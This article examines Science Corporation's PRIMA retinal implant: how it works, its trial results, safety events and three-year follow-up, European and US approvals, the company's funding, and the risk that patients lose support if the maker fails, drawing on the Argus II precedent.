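A camera in a pair of glasses films the scene, and a pocket processor enlarges the image and raises its contrast. The glasses project the image onto the chip in near-infrared light, which the eye's surviving light-detecting cells barely respond to. Each of the chip's 378 pixels turns the light into a small current, which stimulates the retina's bipolar cells. Those cells normally receive signals from the light-detecting cells and still connect to the optic nerve through other neurons. The light also powers the chip, so it needs no battery or wire.

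The trial results use a scale called logMAR. If the finest detail a person can make out covers *a* arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), then

logMAR = log₁₀ *a*

Normal sight is about 0, and higher numbers are worse. Each letter on the eye chart counts for 0.02.

PRIMA's pixels are 0.1 millimetres wide, or about 21 arcminutes on the retina, so the sharpest vision to expect without zoom is log₁₀ 21, or 1.32 on the logMAR scale. Holz, Le Mer and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Restoration with the PRIMA System in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*, measured an average of 1.32 when they showed test shapes directly through the glasses. That is about 20/417, meaning that the person must stand 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight sees from 417 feet.

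Participants' side vision was already about that sharp. They read smaller print with PRIMA because they could zoom in by up to 12 times. Zooming also narrows the view. The chip covers only about 7 degrees of the visual field, so at four times magnification it shows less than 2 degrees of the scene. Hodak compares the experience to looking through a straw at a small, sharp, black-and-white picture that holds a few letters at a time, according to 凤凰网.

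### What happened in the trial

The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the results in October 2025 as *Subretinal Photovoltaic Implant to Restore Vision in Geographic Atrophy Due to AMD*. Surgeons at 17 sites in five European countries implanted the chip in 38 people, whose average age was 79. A year later, researchers tested 32 of them. Of the other six, three had died, one had withdrawn and two were unavailable.

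Those 32 people read an average of 25.5 more letters than before surgery, so they could read letters about a third of the size. For this figure, each person chose whether to use the glasses, and four preferred their natural sight. When everyone wore the glasses, the average gain was 24.5 letters.

The trial's main test was whether more than half the participants would gain at least 10 letters. Of the 32 with results, 26 did, or 81%. The result would hold even if all six missing participants had failed. The success rate would then be 26 out of 38, or 68%, and the probability of doing at least that well with a true rate of 50% is about 0.017.

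The lack of a control group is a bigger weakness. Everyone received the implant and knew it, and the programme included 60 hours of training with a vision specialist, according to Science Corp.'s *Information for Healthcare Professionals*. Practice at reading eye charts probably does not explain the gain, because the participants' sight without the glasses did not change. But the researchers compared sight using PRIMA and its zoom with natural sight without zoom. Holz and colleagues put the typical gain from magnifiers and implanted telescopes at 0.24 logMAR, or 12 letters. PRIMA's gain was twice that, but the magnifiers and telescopes were tested in different studies. A better trial would have given a second group an electronic magnifier and the same training.

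It is also uncertain how much PRIMA changed daily life. At home, 27 of the 32 used it to read letters, numbers or words, and 22 reported medium to high satisfaction. A standard questionnaire about living with poor sight showed no improvement, though the trial was too small to detect a modest one. Science Corporation analysed the data, and an independent safety board reviewed them.

### Harm from the surgery

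Half the participants, 19 people, had a serious adverse event in the first year. The 26 events included six cases of high pressure in the eye, five tears at the edge of the retina and three holes in its centre. Of the 21 that began within two months of surgery, 20 cleared up within another two months. The researchers rated four of the 26 as severe and none as life-threatening. They attributed the events to the operation, or to the operation and the device together, and none to the device alone.

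The area of dead retina also grew faster in the treated eyes, by 8.5 square millimetres in a year compared with 2.5 in the other eyes. The extra 6 square millimetres is one and a half times the area of the chip. Holz and colleagues attribute the difference to changes after surgery. Average natural sight, measured with an eye chart, stayed the same, but the area needs longer monitoring because the treatment is meant to last for years.

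### Does the benefit last?

In October 2026, Science Corp. (2026) announced results from three years after surgery. The averages below are for people wearing the glasses.

| | 6 months | 12 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whose sight was tested | 35 | 32 | 18 |
| Average gain in letters | 16 | 24.5 | 29 |
| Gained at least 15 letters | Not reported | 25 of 32 | 14 of 18 |

Hodak said that PRIMA was "working better at month 36 than it did at month six". The averages support that, but the month 36 average includes fewer than half of the original 38 people. *A brain implant is not a product until it lasts* (BCI, Decoded, 2026) points out that a higher average among the people who remain does not show that anyone improved.

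A simple calculation shows how little it would take to produce the rise after the first year. Suppose the 18 people tested at three years had already gained 29 letters on average at 12 months. The other 14 people tested at 12 months would then have averaged

(32 × 24.5 − 18 × 29) / 14 ≈ 19 letters

So if the people who dropped out had done somewhat worse than the rest, the average would have risen from 24.5 to 29 without any change in anyone's sight. The company did not explain in its announcement why so many people were missing. Given their age, some may have died or become too frail to travel, and a missing test does not mean the implant failed.

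Still, 14 people had a large gain at three years, which shows that PRIMA can keep working that long. Among the 27 people covered by the safety data, three serious adverse events occurred after the first year, and the company attributed none of them to the device alone. In an earlier study of five people, those followed for four years had average sight of 20/135 with the implant.

### Sales and approvals

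PRIMA's European launch began in Germany after the implant received its CE mark in July 2026. Science Corp. said at the time that it was applying country by country for health systems to cover the treatment. Surgeons in Germany are now implanting the chip, with Italy, France and the UK to follow, according to BigGo Finance's *Science Corp Raises $400 Million at $3.5 Billion Valuation* (2026).

The company has applied for US approval under the Humanitarian Device Exemption, which covers devices for conditions affecting no more than 8,000 people in the country a year. The applicant must show that the likely benefit outweighs the risk but does not have to prove effectiveness to the usual standard, which suits a small trial with no control group. According to Dina, the FDA accepted the company's argument that few enough people have the advanced disease in both eyes for PRIMA to qualify. PRIMA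 already has two FDA designations, Breakthrough Device and Humanitarian Use Device, but neither allows the company to sell it. BigGo Finance reports that the company expects a US launch in the first half of 2027.

The exemption limits how many devices a company can sell at a profit each year, and the FDA can withdraw it if the device no longer meets the conditions. Millions of people worldwide have geographic atrophy, but only a small share of Americans with the disease could get PRIMA under the exemption.

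Science Corporation is also testing PRIMA in Stargardt disease, an inherited condition that destroys central vision, often in young people. Science Corp.'s registry entry, *Restoration of Central Vision With the PRIMA Products*, lists a target of five participants at one site and also allows people with retinitis pigmentosa to enrol. The first person with Stargardt disease received the chip at the Sydney Eye Hospital in May 2026. This participant saw single letters in the first training session and read words in the second, which is promising but only one case.

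Hodak plans human trials of a new version in 2027 and hopes for nearly natural sight within five years. That hope looks optimistic. The current pixels are 0.1 millimetres wide and give about 20/417 vision without zoom. Reaching 20/20 would need pixels about 21 times narrower, or roughly 0.005 millimetres. About 440 of them would have to fit in the space of one current pixel, and each would have to stimulate its own few cells without disturbing neighbouring ones.

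PRIMA may also have to compete with better treatments. Drew (2025) lists stem cells that could replace the dead cells, light-sensitive proteins for the surviving ones, and implants in the brain's visual cortex. Holz, who led the trial, said nobody knows which of these approaches will succeed.

### How much of this record belongs to Science Corporation?

Daniel Palanker invented PRIMA at Stanford University, and Pixium Vision, a French company, took it into trials. The first human study began in France in 2017, and a surgeon in Pittsburgh implanted the first device in the US in 2020, according to BrightFocus. Science Corporation was founded in 2021 and acquired PRIMA in 2024, after Pixium had become insolvent.

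The three-year results come from surgery done before Science Corporation owned the chip, which matters for judging the company's experience. Anyone who had lived with the chip for three years by October 2026 must have received it by October 2023. Holz and colleagues credit Science Corporation with designing the trial, presumably because it took over Pixium's role.

Science Corporation's later work is still impressive. It continued the follow-up, analysed the results, won European approval within about two years and started its own trial in Australia. It also makes the current chip. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company produces custom chips at a North Carolina plant it acquired in 2022. Many companies with a good prototype never manage the manufacturing records, inspections and paperwork that approval requires, and Science Corporation would need to be able to handle them again for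 its brain sensor and for the electronics of the biohybrid device.

PRIMA provides almost no evidence about the neurons. It stimulates cells that have been connected to the brain since before birth, whereas a graft on the cortex would have to form new connections. A silicon chip cannot form a tumour, and the immune system does not reject it as it would another person's cells. PRIMA also only stimulates cells and does not record from them. The approval route may not carry over either, because the Humanitarian Device Exemption applies only to devices, and the FDA may treat the biohybrid device as a biological product.

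PRIMA's success counts slightly against the biohybrid plan. The implant let blind people read again with only 378 pixels and good software, which makes the extra risk of a neuron implant harder to justify, at least for reading.

### The money

Science Corp.'s *Science Closes $230 Million Series C*, published in March 2026, put total investment in the company since 2021 at about $490 million. The company raised another $400 million in November. Press reports put its valuation at $1.5 billion in March and $3.5 billion in November. Stan notes that the company did not disclose the November valuation, and Dina attributes it to an unnamed person familiar with the deal.

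The totals do not quite add up:

$490 million + $400 million = $890 million

Stan and Dina report that the company has raised more than $900 million, so at least $10 million is unaccounted for. The March figure was approximate, and the company may have raised a small amount between the two rounds or changed what it counts. The gap is about 1% of the total and makes no difference to the company's prospects.

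If both valuations include the new money, investors received about 15% of the company for $230 million in March and about 11% for $400 million in November. They had become much more confident in eight months. During that time PRIMA won European approval and went on sale, and its three-year results came out. The biohybrid programme gained a surgeon and a public plan for a first sensor, but published no animal or human data. Investors therefore seem to have paid more mainly because of PRIMA, although some may also be betting on the biohybrid programme.

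Dina reports that spending on the biohybrid programme will rise but gives no amount, and the programme's share of the money is not public. It competes for funding with the other projects listed in the March announcement, including the launch of PRIMA, new eye trials, a chip foundry, tools that the company sells to other BCI developers, and Vessel, a system for keeping organs alive outside the body. In Science Corp.'s press release, *Science Corporation Closes $230 Million Series C*, Shahida called it "our imperative" to become the first BCI company to grow large and make a profit. That goal favours PRIMA, which can already earn money.

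Starting with the eye implant, PRIMA, could help the living-neuron interface in the long run. 凤凰网 describes the company's strategy as beginning with sight to prove the technology and build a lasting business. Steady income from PRIMA would let the company spend years on a difficult graft without repeatedly raising money from investors. But if PRIMA sells poorly, the biohybrid programme is the easiest to cut because it has no customers.

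### Who looks after patients if the company fails?

The best-known warning comes from another eye implant, the Argus II, made by the California company Second Sight. It had 60 electrodes on the surface of the retina and a camera in a pair of glasses, and it gave people with retinitis pigmentosa a crude form of sight. Holz and colleagues put the best reported acuity at 1.8 logMAR, much worse than PRIMA's 1.32 without zoom. The FDA approved the Argus II in 2013 under the same exemption that Science Corporation now wants to use.

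More than 350 people received the Argus II. Second Sight then stopped making it to concentrate on a brain implant for the blind, and in March 2020, short of money, it laid off most of its staff. Patients still had the implants in their eyes but had nobody to repair the external parts. In 2022 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* reported that one man's doctors wanted an MRI scan but could not reach the company to ask about the implant. Another man's processor broke, and he had to look for a replacement without the company's help.

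PRIMA patients would face some of the same risks. The chip has no battery and no wire through the wall of the eye, so it should be safer to leave in place than the Argus II. But it works only with the glasses, the pocket processor and the software. If any of these failed and nobody replaced it, the patient would lose the restored sight even though the chip still worked.

Pixium, an earlier maker of PRIMA, became insolvent, but Science Corporation bought the technology and the trial continued. Patients were fortunate that a buyer wanted it. A product with poor sales would be harder to rescue, and a buyer might want the patents without the duty to support implants already in patients.

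Science Corporation did not promise lifelong support when it announced the European launch, the three-year results or the March funding. The trial's planned follow-up was up to 36 months, which its participants have now reached. European rules require implant makers to keep technical documents for at least 15 years after selling the last device, and to give warning before stopping supply if that could seriously harm patients. These requirements do not guarantee that patients can get the glasses used with the implant repaired.

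BCI, Decoded asks who will maintain the software and what happens if a supplier changes direction. The company could respond by putting money for repairs and removals into a separate trust, storing spare glasses, and leaving its designs and software with a third party that could release them if the company closed. None of this would be expensive compared with a $400 million funding round, and the company could do it now, while it has the money.

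The duty would be much heavier for the biohybrid device, because the FDA recommends up to 15 years of follow-up for gene-edited cells. Assuming the company spends $150 million a year, the November money would last less than three years. An ethics committee should therefore ask for a funded plan to meet this duty before the first graft. The sensor test needs much less, if Günel removes the sensor before he closes the scalp.
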